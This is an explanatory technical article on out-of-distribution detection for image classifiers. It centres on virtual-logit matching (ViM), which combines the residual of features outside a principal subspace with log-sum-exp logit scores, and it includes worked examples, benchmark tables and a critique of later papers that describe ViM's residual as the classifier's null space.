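# Virtual-logit matching (ViM) and other outlier scores that combine feature residuals with logits

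## Features, logits and the task of spotting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input resembles a model's training data. Image classifiers need it because they assign every image to one of a fixed list of classes, even when the image shows something not on the list. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) mentions a network that confidently labels a picture of a crab "clapping", although its training set contained nothing related to crabs. The paper's method, virtual-logit matching (ViM), gives each image a number that is high when the image appears unlike the training data. This number combines information from the network's internal description of the image and the scores the network assigns to the classes. Other researchers have since combined these two sources in different ways.

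Inputs that resemble the training data are in-distribution (ID), and those that don't are out-of-distribution (OOD). For classifiers, the distinction usually depends on an input's class rather than its appearance. For an animal classifier trained on dogs, a car is OOD, but a blurry photograph of a dog is still ID (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *OpenOOD v1.5*).

Rejecting images for which the classifier's highest class probability is low only partly works, because networks often assign high probabilities to meaningless inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that the predicted digit had an average probability of 91%.

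### The last layer of a classifier

Most of a network's layers serve to turn the image into a list of N numbers, the feature x. The last layer is linear. It multiplies the feature by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b, which gives one score per class:

l = Wᵀx + b

These C scores are the logits. W has one column wᵢ for each class, and the logit lᵢ is the inner product of wᵢ and the feature x, plus the bias bᵢ. The logit is therefore large when x points in the same direction as wᵢ. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σ exp(lⱼ).

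A post-hoc score is any number computed from the feature, logits or probabilities of a trained network. It requires no retraining, so the classifier's accuracy on familiar images doesn't change. The detector is a threshold on this score. Zhang and colleagues add that post-hoc methods assume by default that the network was trained with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which penalises low probability on the correct class.

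### Three scores from the logits

The oldest of these scores is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. The noise example shows why they did not treat this probability as a reliable measure of confidence, but they found that it still tends to be lower for OOD images than for correctly classified ones. A detector can use it because detection depends only on how the score ranks images.

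The maximum logit score is the largest logit lᵢ, taken without applying the softmax. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed it for classifiers with hundreds or thousands of classes, many of them near-duplicates. Given an ordinary image of one such class, the classifier may spread probability over several similar classes. The maximum probability is then low because the exact class is hard to tell, even though the image is not unusual. The largest logit does not shrink when similar classes also score well.

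The log-sum-exp score, ln Σ exp(lᵢ), is a smooth version of the maximum. For C classes, it lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus ln C. Suppose a three-class network gives one image the logits 8, 2 and 1, and another the logits 5, −1 and −2. Each logit in the second set is 3 lower, so the softmax probabilities are identical, with a maximum of 0.997, but the log-sum-exp scores are 8.003 and 5.003. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards any information in their overall level.

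Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, brought this score into OOD detection and showed how it relates to the older one:

ln(maximum probability) = maximum logit − log-sum-exp

Both terms on the right tend to be larger for ID inputs, so the subtraction cancels part of the signal. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, is given one ID image and one picture of a house number. The maximum probabilities are 1.0 and 0.99, while the log-sum-exp scores are 11.19 and 7.11. It is less clear why training should raise the score for familiar inputs. Liu and colleagues argue that the loss pushes up the logit of the correct class, which dominates the sum. But the loss depends only on probabilities, so it would not distinguish the two images with logits 8, 2, 1 and 5, −1, −2. The argument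 therefore makes a higher score plausible but does not guarantee it. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports the same tendency in experiments, where OOD images often have flatter logits with a lower peak, even when the mean logit is about the same.

Signs are easy to confuse in this literature. The energy of an input, at the usual temperature of 1, is the negative of its log-sum-exp score, so familiar inputs should have low energy. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) follows this convention. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the same formula but assigns lower energy to OOD inputs, which is backwards for that formula. From here on, the log-sum-exp score is not negated, so it is high when the model is confident. Outlier scores are high for unfamiliar inputs, so they subtract log-sum-exp, which is the same as adding the energy.

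### Projection, principal components and the residual

The other source of evidence is the feature itself. Suppose each feature has only two numbers, so we can plot it as a point, and the training points form a long thin cloud along a sloping line through the origin. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds that line. Among all lines through the origin, it has the largest sum of squared lengths when the points are projected onto it.

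Suppose we drop a perpendicular from a new point to the line. The foot of the perpendicular is the point's orthogonal projection, the part of it that lies along the line. The residual is the arrow from the foot to the point. If the line runs through the origin in the direction (0.8, 0.6) and the new point is (3, 4), the foot lies 4.8 units along the line, at (3.84, 2.88), and the residual is (−0.84, 1.12), with a length of 1.4. By Pythagoras, 4.8² + 1.4² = 5². The point (80, 60) is 100 units from the origin but exactly on the line, so its residual is zero. The residual therefore measures how far a point departs from the directions in which the training data vary, not its distance from the training data.

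Real features have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a subspace of D dimensions takes the place of the line. Stack the training features as the rows of a matrix X and compute the eigenvectors of XᵀX. Each eigenvalue is the total squared length of the training features along its eigenvector. The D eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the principal subspace P, and the rest form the columns of a matrix R. The residual of a feature x is RRᵀx. The residual score, as Wang and colleagues define it, is the length of that vector:

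Residual(x) = ‖RRᵀx‖

The length of the residual is already an outlier score, and it uses no logits. Choosing the D directions does not involve the classifier's weights or the class labels. Textbook PCA first subtracts the mean feature, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) do the same in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* when they filter features through such a subspace. ViM measures from a different origin. It also scales the residual's length and treats it as the logit of one extra class.

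The null space of the weights consists of the directions z for which Wᵀz = 0. Such directions always exist when N is larger than C. Since Wᵀ(x + λz) = Wᵀx for any λ, a feature can move any distance along one of them without changing the logits. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (Cook, Zare and Gader, 2020) bases an outlier detector on this fact.

Two other feature scores appear as competitors throughout the literature. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Mahalanobis distance as an outlier score. It is the distance from a feature to the nearest class mean, with more weight given to directions in which training features vary little. The nearest-neighbour score from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022)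 is the distance to the k-th closest training feature after every feature is scaled to length one. In the picture on paper, the point (80, 60) has no residual but a very large Mahalanobis distance. Its nearest-neighbour distance would be small, because scaling it to length one puts it back among the training points.

### AUROC and FPR95

Suppose a detector gives 20 ID images the outlier scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. Of ten OOD images, three get scores of 12.5, 16.5 and 18.5, and the other seven score above 20.

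AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD image scores higher than a random ID image. The seven high-scoring OOD images score higher than all 20 ID images, and the other three score higher than 12, 16 and 18 of them. The OOD image therefore scores higher in 186 of the 200 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 93%. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%.

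FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD images a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the ID images. In this example, that threshold accepts the 19 ID images with scores up to 19. It also accepts three of the ten OOD images, so the FPR95 is 30%, where lower is better. A detector can have an AUROC above 90% and still accept nearly a third of the OOD images.

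Papers disagree about which group counts as "positive". *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses the ID images, as in the calculation above. Zhang and colleagues use the OOD images, so their FPR95 must be the share of ID images rejected when the detector catches 95% of the outliers. With the toy scores, catching 95% of ten outliers means catching all ten, which also means rejecting the eight ID images scoring 13 or more, so FPR95 becomes 40%. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found that papers using one definition cite papers using the other without saying which they mean. Below, FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted unless a source is known to differ. AUROC stays the same if the groups are swapped and the sign of the score is flipped. Guessing gives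 an FPR95 of about 95% under either definition, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which treats anomalies as positives, reports the same value for an uninformative detector.

Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the maximum probability with the maximum logit on a classifier with 1,000 classes and raised the AUROC against pictures of textures from 80% to 87%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten quite distinct classes, the same change raised the average AUROC from 90.08% to 90.22%.

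### The test sets

Most comparisons of hybrid scores use ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, as the ID data. Eight sets of outliers recur in these comparisons. Wang and colleagues built one of them, OpenImage-O. *MOS* (2021) selected the iNaturalist, SUN and Places images from larger collections, and *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports how many images each of these sets contains. SSB-Hard comes from the Semantic Shift Benchmark of *Open-Set Recognition* (2021). The benchmark's hard unknown classes look much more like the known classes than its easy ones do.

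NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", exists because the other sets include images that show objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) counted such images among 400 random images from each of the common test sets. The last column gives their counts.

| Test set | Images | Content | Actually ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | Varied Flickr photographs, picked one by one without a list of topics | 4.9% |
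| Textures | 5,640 | Surface patterns, such as striped or bubbly | 25.6% |
| iNaturalist | 10,000 | Plants from 110 classes | 2.5% |
| ImageNet-O | 2,000 | Images chosen because they fool a classifier | 20.2% |
| SUN | 10,000 | Scenes from 50 categories | no count |
| Places | about 10,000 | Mostly outdoor scenes from 50 categories | 59.5% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 64 classes, with a manual check of every image | excluded by design |
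| SSB-Hard | 49,000 | 980 classes from the larger ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |

Some overlaps are clear from the labels, such as the category "hayfield" in Places and the class "hay" in ImageNet-1K. Others come from what a photograph happens to show, such as a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures. Wang and colleagues dropped four overlapping texture categories from their tests, but Bitterwolf and colleagues still found ID objects in about 20% of the remaining images.

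Researchers also sort test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD. In *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD images differ from the training data only in meaning, while far-OOD images also come from a visibly different domain. That rule is hard to apply to ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet test sets by how hard they are for existing detectors. SSB-Hard and NINCO are near-OOD, while iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O are far-OOD. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) still uses these five sets. On a standard ResNet-50, the maximum softmax probability reaches an AUROC of 76.02% on the near-OOD sets and 85.23% on the far-OOD sets.

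ID images in an outlier test set bias comparisons between detectors as well as adding noise. A detector that accepts a picture because it correctly recognises the hay in it is marked wrong, and better detectors are marked wrong this way more often. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the ID images from their Places sample, the false positive rate of a vision transformer fell by 19.6% with the maximum softmax probability and by 26.3% with the Mahalanobis distance, which is a feature score. On that set, at least, contamination had hidden part of the feature score's advantage.

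## How ViM turns a residual into an extra class

ViM adds an extra class to a trained classifier to represent inputs that don't belong to the classes it learned. The extra class has no training images and no fixed weight vector. ViM computes its logit, which Wang and colleagues call the virtual logit, from the length of the input's residual, so the logit is large when the feature lies far from the principal subspace. A softmax over the virtual and ordinary logits then gives the extra class a probability, which is the outlier score.

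### Fitting the detector

Fitting happens once, before any new input arrives. It requires the last layer's weights and bias and the features of a sample of training images, but not the images' labels. Wang and colleagues used 200,000 random images from ImageNet-1K.

1. **Shift the origin.** Compute o = −(Wᵀ)⁺b and subtract it from every training feature.
2. **Find the main directions.** Compute the eigenvectors of XᵀX, with the shifted features as the rows of X.
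3. **Split the directions.** Keep the top D eigenvectors for P and the other N − D for R.
4. **Compute the matching constant.** Divide the mean largest logit of the training images by their mean residual length. The result is α.

The shift removes the bias from the logits. The pseudoinverse gives the shortest vector that solves a set of linear equations, so o is the shortest feature vector at which every logit is zero. The logits are then l = Wᵀ(x − o), and each one is the inner product of a weight vector and the shifted feature. This is exact when the C weight vectors are linearly independent, which requires N to be at least C. With more classes than feature dimensions, o is usually only a least-squares fit, but a program can still compute the logits from the original formula with the bias.

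This shift replaces the mean subtraction in textbook PCA. In the open-source Python library pytorch-ood, *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.vim* passes the shifted features to a standard covariance routine, with an option set to treat them as already centred. The routine therefore does not subtract the mean, and it returns XᵀX divided by the number of images, which has the same eigenvectors as XᵀX.

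ViM scales the residual length by α because the softmax exponentiates its inputs. An unscaled residual length of 0.5 next to a logit of 10 would receive almost no probability, and so would a residual three times as long. Multiplying by α gives the virtual logit the same mean as the largest ordinary logit over the training images.

### Scoring an input

For each new input, the network computes the feature x and the logits as usual. ViM adds four short steps.

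1. Subtract o from the feature.
2. Compute the length of the residual, ‖RRᵀ(x − o)‖.
3. Multiply the length by α to get the virtual logit l₀.
4. Append l₀ to the C ordinary logits, apply the softmax and read off the probability of the extra class.

Written as a formula, the score is

ViM(x) = exp(l₀) / (exp(l₀) + Σ exp(lᵢ)), with l₀ = α‖RRᵀ(x − o)‖

A long residual raises this probability, and large ordinary logits lower it. The detector classifies an input as OOD when the probability exceeds a threshold.

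An ordinary logit is the inner product of the shifted feature with a fixed weight vector wᵢ. The virtual logit is also an inner product with that feature, but its weight vector has length α and points along the input's own residual. Among vectors of length α orthogonal to P, this one gives the largest inner product with the feature. The extra class therefore behaves like a class whose weight vector changes direction with each input's residual, and its logit can never be negative.

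Adding the extra class lowers every ordinary class's probability by the same proportion, so the order of those classes stays the same and the user can still report the top ordinary class as the prediction.

### What it costs

Wang and colleagues describe the extra work per input as comparable to that of the network's last layer, and the matrix sizes support this. The columns of R are orthonormal, so ‖RRᵀx‖ equals ‖Rᵀx‖, and computing the norm takes only one matrix multiplication, by Rᵀ. The table shows the count for the two networks in the paper's main experiments, BiT (a convolutional network in the ResNet family) and ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer).

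| | BiT | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature dimensions, N | 2,048 | 768 |
| Directions kept in P, D | 1,000 | 512 |
| Directions left for the residual, N − D | 1,048 | 256 |
| Multiplications for the 1,000 logits | 2,048,000 | 768,000 |
| Multiplications for the residual | 2,146,304 | 196,608 |

The rest of the network needs billions of multiplications per image, so ViM's share is negligible.

Fitting takes more computation, but still a modest amount. For BiT, forming XᵀX from 200,000 features takes about 840 billion multiplications, and the eigendecomposition of a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix adds a little more. Running the 200,000 images through the network takes far more computation than either. Afterwards the detector only has to store o, R and α and can discard the training features, whereas the nearest-neighbour score has to keep a bank of them to search.

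Wang and colleagues also timed the scores on an Intel Xeon processor, with the features already extracted. ViM took 1.49 seconds for the 17,632 images in OpenImage-O, less than a tenth of a millisecond per image. The residual score alone took 1.70 seconds. ViM computes the same residual and then does more work, so a difference of this size isn't evidence that ViM is the faster method.

The Mahalanobis distance took 2,135 seconds on the same images, over 1,400 times as long as ViM. Much of that gap probably comes from the implementation. All classes share one covariance matrix, so a program can transform each feature vector once and compare it with 1,000 class means transformed in advance. For BiT's features, that takes about 6 million multiplications, roughly three times as many as computing the residual.

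### The sum form

Wang and colleagues also give a simpler expression that ranks inputs in exactly the same order. Let S stand for Σ exp(lᵢ) and p for the virtual class's probability:

p = exp(l₀) / (exp(l₀) + S)

1/p − 1 = S / exp(l₀)

−ln(1/p − 1) = l₀ − ln S

The left side of the last line is the log-odds of p, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The right side is the virtual logit minus the log-sum-exp score:

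α‖residual‖ − ln Σ exp(lᵢ)

The sign of the energy also causes confusion in this sum form of ViM. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar objects within images, summarises ViM as the virtual logit "minus the energy score". That is correct only if "energy" means log-sum-exp without a minus sign, which is also how Wang and colleagues use the word when they discuss this formula. A programmer who subtracts the output of a standard energy function would treat weak logits as a sign that an input is familiar, and would get a much worse detector.

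The log-odds function is strictly increasing, so ranking inputs by log-odds gives the same order as ranking them by probability. AUROC depends only on which input in each ID–OOD pair scores higher, so it does not change. FPR95 does not change either, because the transformed threshold accepts the same inputs.

The transformation does change the gaps between scores. This doesn't matter when ViM is used alone, but it matters when averaging ViM with another detector, because averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds can rank inputs differently. The argument also doesn't cover changes to α. Multiplying the residual by a constant doesn't change the ranking when the residual is the only score, but in ViM it shifts the balance between the two terms.

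The sum form can separate high-scoring inputs whose probabilities a computer rounds to the same value. The probability rounds to exactly 1 once the sum form exceeds about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic, or about 37 in 64-bit arithmetic. If the largest logit is typically 10, an input with that largest logit and a residual three times the average has a virtual logit of 30 and a sum-form score of about 20. In 32-bit arithmetic, its probability and that of an input scoring 40 both round to 1, so the detector can't rank the two inputs, even if one is ID and the other OOD. This happens only at the top of the scale, because floating-point numbers are much more finely spaced near 0 than near 1.

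The sum form still contains exponentials, and exp(89) is already too large for a 32-bit number. The usual remedy is to subtract the largest logit m before exponentiating and add it back afterwards:

ln Σ exp(lᵢ) = m + ln Σ exp(lᵢ − m)

Every exponent is then zero or negative. pytorch-ood computes the sum form with a library function that already does this, but it also limits every logit to the range from −100 to 100, to prevent overflow according to a comment in the code. The limit is unnecessary with that function, and it would not prevent overflow without it, since exp(100) is also too large. It only affects inputs with logits outside the range. For an input with a logit of 120, the model would appear less confident than it is, and the outlier score would be 20 too high.

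### Why an ordinary input scores about one half

By the definition of α, the virtual logit and the largest ordinary logit have the same mean over the training images. The average sum-form score on those images is therefore

mean(l₀) − mean(log-sum-exp) = mean(maximum logit) − mean(log-sum-exp)

The right side is the average of ln(maximum probability), by the identity that Liu and colleagues used to relate the two logit scores. If a network assigns probabilities near one to its predictions on the training images, this average is close to zero, and a score of zero corresponds to a virtual-class probability of one half.

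The average score starts somewhat lower for a less confident network. If the maximum probability is typically 0.9, the average score is about ln 0.9 = −0.11, which corresponds to a virtual-class probability of 0.47. If the maximum is typically 0.5, the virtual-class probability falls to one third. With C classes, the average score always lies between −ln C and 0, which is −6.9 to 0 for ImageNet-1K.

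The virtual class's probability can vary widely between images. If the largest logit is typically 10, a residual 20% longer than average adds 2 to the sum form, which raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.88. A residual 20% shorter lowers it to 0.12.

ViM's output is therefore not the probability that an input is OOD. The extra class often scores higher than every ordinary class on ID images, so rejecting every input for which the extra class ranks first could reject a large share of the ID data. The user avoids this by setting the threshold from the scores of ID images.

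### A worked example

Consider a classifier with three feature dimensions and two classes. Its weight vectors are w₁ = (1, 0, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1, 0), and its bias is zero, so the origin stays where it is. The logits are simply the first two coordinates of the feature. There are four training features:

(4, 0, 0.5), (4, 0, −0.5), (0, 4, 0.5) and (0, 4, −0.5)

For these features, XᵀX is diagonal, with entries 32, 32 and 1. With D = 2, the principal subspace is the plane of the first two coordinates, and the residual is the third coordinate. Every training feature has a largest logit of 4 and a residual length of 0.5, so α = 4 / 0.5 = 8. The table lists scores for one training feature and three new ones.

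| Feature | Log-sum-exp | Residual length | Virtual logit | Sum form | Virtual-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0.5) | 4.02 | 0.5 | 4.0 | −0.02 | 0.495 |
| (4, 0, 1.5) | 4.02 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 7.98 | 0.9997 |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | 1.69 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.31 | 0.91 |
| (1, 1, 0.1) | 1.69 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.89 | 0.29 |

All four training features score −0.02, so a sensible threshold lies just above that. The input (4, 0, 1.5) has the same logits as a training feature, so no score computed from logits alone could distinguish them. ViM rejects it because its residual is three times as long as a training feature's. The input (1, 1, 0.5) has an ordinary residual, but ViM rejects it because its logits for the two classes are equal and low.

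The logits of (1, 1, 0.1) are just as weak, and a detector that used only the logits would flag it. ViM accepts it, and even gives it a lower outlier score than the training features. Its log-sum-exp score is 2.33 lower than theirs, which raises the outlier score by the same amount. But its residual is 0.4 shorter, which lowers the outlier score by 3.2 after multiplying by α. ViM accepts every input of the form (1, 1, z) with z between about −0.21 and 0.21.

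This is a general property of sums. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) propose a different hybrid that also adds two scores. They argue that a sum works like a logical "or", where either anomaly is enough to trigger detection. That describes the second and third rows of the table, where one term is abnormal and the other is ordinary. But in the last row, one term is abnormal and the other is unusually reassuring, so the two cancel.

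The same arithmetic applies when a feature grows or shrinks along a line through the origin. The input (40, 0, 5) is ten times the first training feature. Its virtual logit and log-sum-exp score are both 40, so it scores almost exactly zero, although it lies far from all the training data. The feature (0, 0, 0) has no residual and two logits of zero, so it scores −ln 2 = −0.69. With 1,000 classes, a feature at the origin would score −6.9, and ViM would accept it easily although the logits contain no evidence for any class.

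In practice, ViM sometimes accepts outliers that a logit-based score would reject. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested it on simple synthetic images, using a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. ViM accepted all 400 plain white images and 46% of the plain grey ones, while the maximum softmax probability rejected them all. A short residual would explain this, but so would high logits for many classes at once, since those also produce a low maximum probability. The false positive rates alone don't show which explanation is correct.

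### The residual is not the null space of the weights

Later papers sometimes describe ViM as if it measured the part of a feature that the classifier ignores. For example, Yang and colleagues write that ViM projects features onto "the classifier's null space". In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) present ViM's score as the length of the feature's component in that null space, and add that ViM finds the space by PCA on the features. Their formula for ViM also omits the logits, so it is closer to the residual score than to ViM.

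The null space depends only on the weights, whereas ViM's residual directions are those in which the training features have the least squared length. DEEL's *Virtual Logit Matching (VIM) method*, a tutorial for a software library, correctly describes the residual as the projection onto the principal vectors that explain the least variance. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) contrasts ViM's residual, which it describes as coming from the principal components of the training data, with its own method, which takes a subspace from the classifier so that it can work without training data.

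In the three-dimensional example, the two spaces coincide because the weights ignore the third coordinate and the features also vary least in it. The spaces differ in the following four-dimensional example. Suppose the weights ignore the third and fourth coordinates, and the training features are (4, 0, ±3, ±0.5) and (0, 4, ±3, ±0.5), with every combination of signs. The features vary a lot in the third coordinate and little in the fourth. With D = 3, ViM therefore includes the third coordinate in P and measures the residual only along the fourth, and α is again 8.

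A new input, (4, 0, 0, 3), has a null-space component of length 3, close to the 3.04 of every training feature, so a detector based on this length would not flag it. ViM's residual is 3 for the new input and 0.5 for the training features, which gives sum-form scores of 19.98 and −0.02, respectively.

The null-space score of Cook and colleagues would also miss this input. It divides the length of the feature's component outside the weights' null space by the length of the whole feature. This ratio is 0.80 for both the new input and the training features. Cook and colleagues trained their networks with an extra loss term for this ratio, but Wang and colleagues computed it on an ordinary trained network and compared it with the residual score. On pictures of textures with BiT, the null-space score reached an AUROC of 95.50%, and the residual score 97.66%.

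BiT has 2,048 feature dimensions and 1,000 classes, so if its weight vectors are linearly independent, their null space has 1,048 dimensions. ViM with D = 1,000 also leaves 1,048 dimensions for the residual. The two subspaces need not be the same, because the null space is determined by the weights, while ViM chooses the residual directions using the variance of the training features.

ViT-B/16 has 768 feature dimensions and 1,000 classes. The class weight vectors normally span the whole feature space, so their null space contains only the zero vector. ViM still measures its residual along 256 directions. Implementing ViM for this network from the null-space description would give every image a residual of zero, and computing α would require dividing by zero.

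The two spaces are easy to confuse because they nearly agree in some networks. Ben Ammar and colleagues build on neural collapse, a pattern that can appear when training continues long after the network has stopped making errors on its training images. The features of each class gather around their class mean, and the class means line up with the weight vectors. In a fully collapsed network, the features vary almost entirely within the space that the weights span, so the complement of a principal subspace of the right size is roughly the null space. But Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured collapse across many trained classifiers and found that its degree varies with how the network was trained.

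When the residual space differs from the null space, moving a feature vector along one of ViM's residual directions can change the logits, which a move within the null space cannot do. In a network like ViT-B/16, which has no null space, every move along a residual direction changes at least one logit. The same departure from the training data can therefore raise the virtual logit and also raise or lower the log-sum-exp score that ViM subtracts from it.

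## Why features and logits catch different outliers

Adding a residual to the logits is worthwhile only if each detects outliers that the other misses. Wang and colleagues argue that this should happen often. A network loses part of the feature when it computes the logits, and outliers often differ from the training data in the lost part. The residual can measure that difference, but it doesn't indicate which class the input resembles, and some outliers can be detected only from that information. Logit scores and the residual should therefore fail on different images. Each step of this argument has exceptions, some of which affect the networks in their own experiments.

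### What the logits leave out

In BiT, the null space of the weights has at least 1,048 dimensions, and moving the feature within it changes no logit. Cook and colleagues illustrate this by adding noise from a network's null space to an image. The network could not distinguish the result from the original, although a person would easily see the corruption.

ViT-B/16 normally has no directions in which the feature can change without changing the logits, so anyone with the logits, weights and bias could solve for the feature and compute the residual from it. The usual scores discard this information. Log-sum-exp, for example, barely moves when a change in the feature affects only the small logits.

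Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *COSTARR* about single classes, whose weight vectors contain many values close to zero. They compared 40 images of one ImageNet class with the NINCO images that Hiera-H, a large vision transformer, most confidently assigned to that class. The average logits were close, at 8.959 and 8.143, although the feature vectors looked clearly different. Their score, which also compares the feature with its class average, separated the groups better, averaging 0.647 and 0.369. But they chose the outliers for high confidence, so similar logits were to be expected. The example shows that such outliers exist, but not how common they are.

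### Whether outliers differ in that part

The best evidence that features and logits catch different outliers comes from the Textures dataset. On BiT, the residual had an AUROC of 97.66%, while the best score computed only from logits or probabilities had 86.92%. That score was KL matching, which compares the output probabilities with the average output for each class. Ben Ammar and colleagues also observed that ID and OOD features tend to be orthogonal, which would give outliers a large component outside the training subspace.

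However, a classifier learns features that distinguish its own classes, and those features may not distinguish a new class from the old ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Adding logits can't solve this problem, because the network computes them from the same features. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) raises the same objection in anomaly detection, where detectors consistently miss anomalies when the pretrained network represents their new features poorly.

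Li and colleagues also tried to estimate how much of the error is unavoidable. They trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features, which no real detector would have. The OOD images came from ImageNet-OOD, which consists of ImageNet-21K classes that don't overlap with ImageNet-1K. Even with features from a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 95%. Li and colleagues treat the shortfall as error that no feature-based method can remove, which is too strong a conclusion. A linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary, and the length of a residual is not a linear function of the feature. If outliers had long residuals pointing in every direction, the residual score would detect them, but the linear classifier might not.

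They also used the test outliers to decide how many principal components to keep, which improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. This is a more serious problem for ViM than their other result, because different kinds of outliers differ from the training data in different directions, and ViM has to choose its residual directions without seeing any outliers.

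### What the residual leaves out

An input can lie close to the principal subspace without resembling any class. In the earlier three-dimensional example, where the logits are the first two coordinates, the feature (−4, −4, 0.5) has a residual of 0.5, the same as every training feature. But both of its logits are −4, whereas every training feature has a largest logit of 4. Although the residual score could not distinguish this input from the training data, a logit score would flag it.

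Wang and colleagues use this limitation to explain BiT's results on the iNaturalist plants, where the residual reached an AUROC of 76.76% and the maximum softmax probability reached 87.92%. They argue that recognising unfamiliar plants requires fine distinctions between classes. The Mahalanobis distance, a feature score that uses class means, unlike the residual, reached 85.70%, which fits this explanation.

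Results for other networks fit it less well. On Swin, a vision transformer, the residual alone reached 98.89% on the same plants, while the best score from logits or probabilities reached 95.72%. The residual also did slightly better on DeiT, another transformer. Whether detecting an outlier set requires class information therefore depends on the network's features as well as the images.

The class information in the logits is also ambiguous, because a network can be unsure about familiar images too. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one class, and Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Networks can also be confident about outliers. On the "striped" category of Textures, the logit-based scores did about as well as guessing, although some of the confidence was justified because the category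 includes zebras, which are an ImageNet class.

### Whether the two scores fail on different images

Wang and colleagues looked for images that only one kind of score detects. They took the 5% of outliers that the residual ranked as most unusual and removed those that KL matching placed in its top half, then repeated this with the two scores swapped. They show examples of both kinds, so each score detects some outliers that the other misses, but they don't report how many.

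Li and colleagues tested the idea more directly by adding the normalised Mahalanobis distance and maximum softmax probability. On Textures, the sum detected outliers better than either score alone for some networks. On iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, it had no clear advantage, and ViM didn't consistently beat the two single scores either. The mistakes of the two kinds of score therefore overlap much more on some datasets than on others.

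Adding the two scores can help as long as one is often clearly right when the other is wrong and the sum gives each a reasonable weight. The scores don't have to fail independently, though some later methods rely on that stronger assumption.

### The original experiment

In 2022, Wang and colleagues compared ViM with eight other post-hoc scores on four sets of outliers, using ImageNet-1K as the ID data. They fitted the subspace on 200,000 training images. The table shows the AUROC, in percent, of seven of the nine scores on BiT. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing log-sum-exp.

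| Score | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.16 | 79.80 | 87.92 | 57.12 | 77.25 |
| Log-sum-exp | 84.77 | 81.09 | 84.47 | 63.59 | 78.48 |
| KL matching | 88.96 | 86.92 | 92.95 | 65.68 | 83.63 |
| Residual | 80.58 | 97.66 | 76.76 | 81.57 | 84.14 |
| ReAct | 88.94 | 90.64 | 91.45 | 67.07 | 84.53 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 83.10 | 97.33 | 85.70 | 80.37 | 86.62 |
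| ViM | 91.54 | 98.92 | 89.30 | 83.87 | 90.91 |

ViM beat both of its parts, the residual and log-sum-exp, on all four sets. If the two parts ranked images identically, adding them would not change the ranking, so their errors must differ. The improvement over the better part was largest on OpenImage-O (6.8 points), where the two parts performed about equally well, and smallest on Textures (1.3 points), where the residual alone left little room for improvement.

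ViM also had the lowest average FPR95, 41.46%, compared with 53.34% for the Mahalanobis distance. It still accepted about four in ten outliers on average, and 61.50% of those in ImageNet-O.

### The weak result on iNaturalist

ViM came third on iNaturalist, behind KL matching and ReAct. Wang and colleagues suggest that these images have too little residual for ViM to use. The average residual lengths on BiT support this:

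| | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-O | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average residual length | 4.65 | 5.04 | 5.16 | 8.16 |
| AUROC of the residual alone (%) | 76.76 | 80.58 | 81.57 | 97.66 |

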